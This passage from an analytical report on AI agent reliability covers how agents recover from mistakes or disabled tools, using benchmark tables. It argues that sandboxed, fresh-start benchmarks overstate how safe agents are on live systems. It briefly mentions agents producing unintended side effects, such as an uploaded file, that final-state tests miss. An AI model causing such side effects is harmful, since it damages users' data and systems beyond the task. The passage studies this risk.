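| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and some margins exceed four points, so none of these changes is clearly real. A separate comparison with three runs gives better evidence of a benefit. Qwen's success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when it received the history up to the target instead of a summary, though this was the best of four variants and the average gain was 2.1 points.

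Recovery can make an agent worse when the attempted repair fails. Once the later history is removed, the agent acts as though it is back at the earlier step, even when it isn't. In one run, a terminal window covered the screen after the attempted repair, but the agent tried to scroll through a font menu that was no longer open. Similarly, Pakhomov and colleagues found that cleaning up an agent's history does harm if the error is still in the environment.

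### When a tool stops working

An agent sometimes needs a new plan even when it has made no mistake to undo. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 830 questions about the contents of databases. An agent answers by calling functions, which it must search for in a library of 4,450. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions, one that calls a single function and another that combines two or more.

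When the agent tries a suitable function, the benchmark can disable it and return a message that the function is unavailable and the agent should try another. The other solution still works, so an expert who knew the library would lose only a turn or so. This makes the environment very forgiving by the theory's standard. The table shows how often models answered correctly.

| Model | All functions work | First choice disabled |
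|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Accuracy fell by between 36% and 45% of its original value. Larger models did better overall but were not clearly more resilient to the failures. Most wrong answers (53% to 66%) came from searches that never returned the right function. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, with no search, disabling one of them did little harm.

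Part of the drop would occur even in an agent that adapts well, because it has to find two solutions instead of one. If each search succeeds 64% of the time, independently of the other, both succeed 41% of the time, close to Llama 3.3's 38.9%. The same calculation gives 51% for Gemini, well above the 41.1% it achieved. Because some questions are easier than others, success on both searches should be more likely than these figures, so poor adaptation probably explains some of the drop for the other models too.

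When a question had become impossible, Llama 3.3 often gave up before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying. Both models date from 2024, and the study did not include models trained to reason at length, so newer agents may do better. Still, the study shows that a small μ does not guarantee good performance, since the agents often failed to find another route to the answer even when one was open and the error message was explicit.

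### How much benchmark scores owe to forgiving environments

Most agent benchmarks run in sandboxes and start every task from a fresh copy of the environment. A coding agent on SWE-bench Verified can break the project repeatedly and still succeed if its final patch passes the tests. Its mistakes use up turns, but they can't damage a customer's data or make the next task harder.

Benchmark task selection can also favor predictable environments. Bang and colleagues left out tasks that needed a Google Drive account, then removed about a third of the remaining cases by requiring three successful replays. Both choices make a controlled experiment possible, but they exclude some of the services and unstable programs that agents encounter at work. METR similarly acknowledges that few of its tasks are punishing.

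Tests that score an agent on the final state or answer also usually miss side effects they were not written to detect, such as the uploaded file in OpenAI's example.

An environment where mistakes can be undone limits the damage they do, but it can't explain good scores by itself. Terminal agents often fail even in sandboxes, where mistakes do no outside harm, partly because they have so little time to recover from a decisive error before the run is lost. An agent that does well on such tasks must either avoid serious mistakes or repair many of them, and pretraining could help with both.

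The two-state model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose an agent slips on 2% of its turns, repairs every reversible slip and works on tasks of 100 turns. It completes about 98% of the tasks if 1% of its slips are irreversible, but only about 82% if 10% are, even though its skill is the same.

In real work, successive tasks also take place in the same environment, so irreversible damage persists from one task to the next. If the agent with 1% irreversible slips does 100 of these tasks in a row on a company's live systems, it has about a 14% chance of finishing them all without irreversible damage. The same agent would score 98% on a benchmark that starts each task from a fresh copy.
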